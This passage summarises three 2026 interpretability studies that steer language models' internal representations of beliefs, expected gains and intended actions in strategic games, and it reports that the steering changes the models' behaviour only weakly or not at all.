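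Altering a model's belief often affects its actions less than expected. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports experiments on models playing repeated two-player games, a form of poker and a word-guessing game. The researchers found internal activity that represented the model's belief about its opponent or the secret word, and shifted it towards a different belief. The model's actions changed consistently but only a little. A model may therefore represent information but make little use of it. This could explain why the reasoning models in Guiomar and colleagues' task name the most probable button at the end but often don't press it while gathering evidence.

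*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar intervention on activity that represents how much a model stands to gain from each action. The intervention shifted the model's preferences weakly, and only in some kinds of game. Random changes of the same size, used as a control, had almost no effect in the two Qwen models, so the weak shift is probably real.

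*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that activity near the end of a model's reasoning predicted how firmly it had settled on an action, with a correlation of 0.77. But the study found no evidence that this activity determined the action. Pushing it towards a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push used as a control. The researchers changed only certain layers and directions, and they had no intervention known to work on this model for comparison, so the model may use this information in a form that their method didn't reach.
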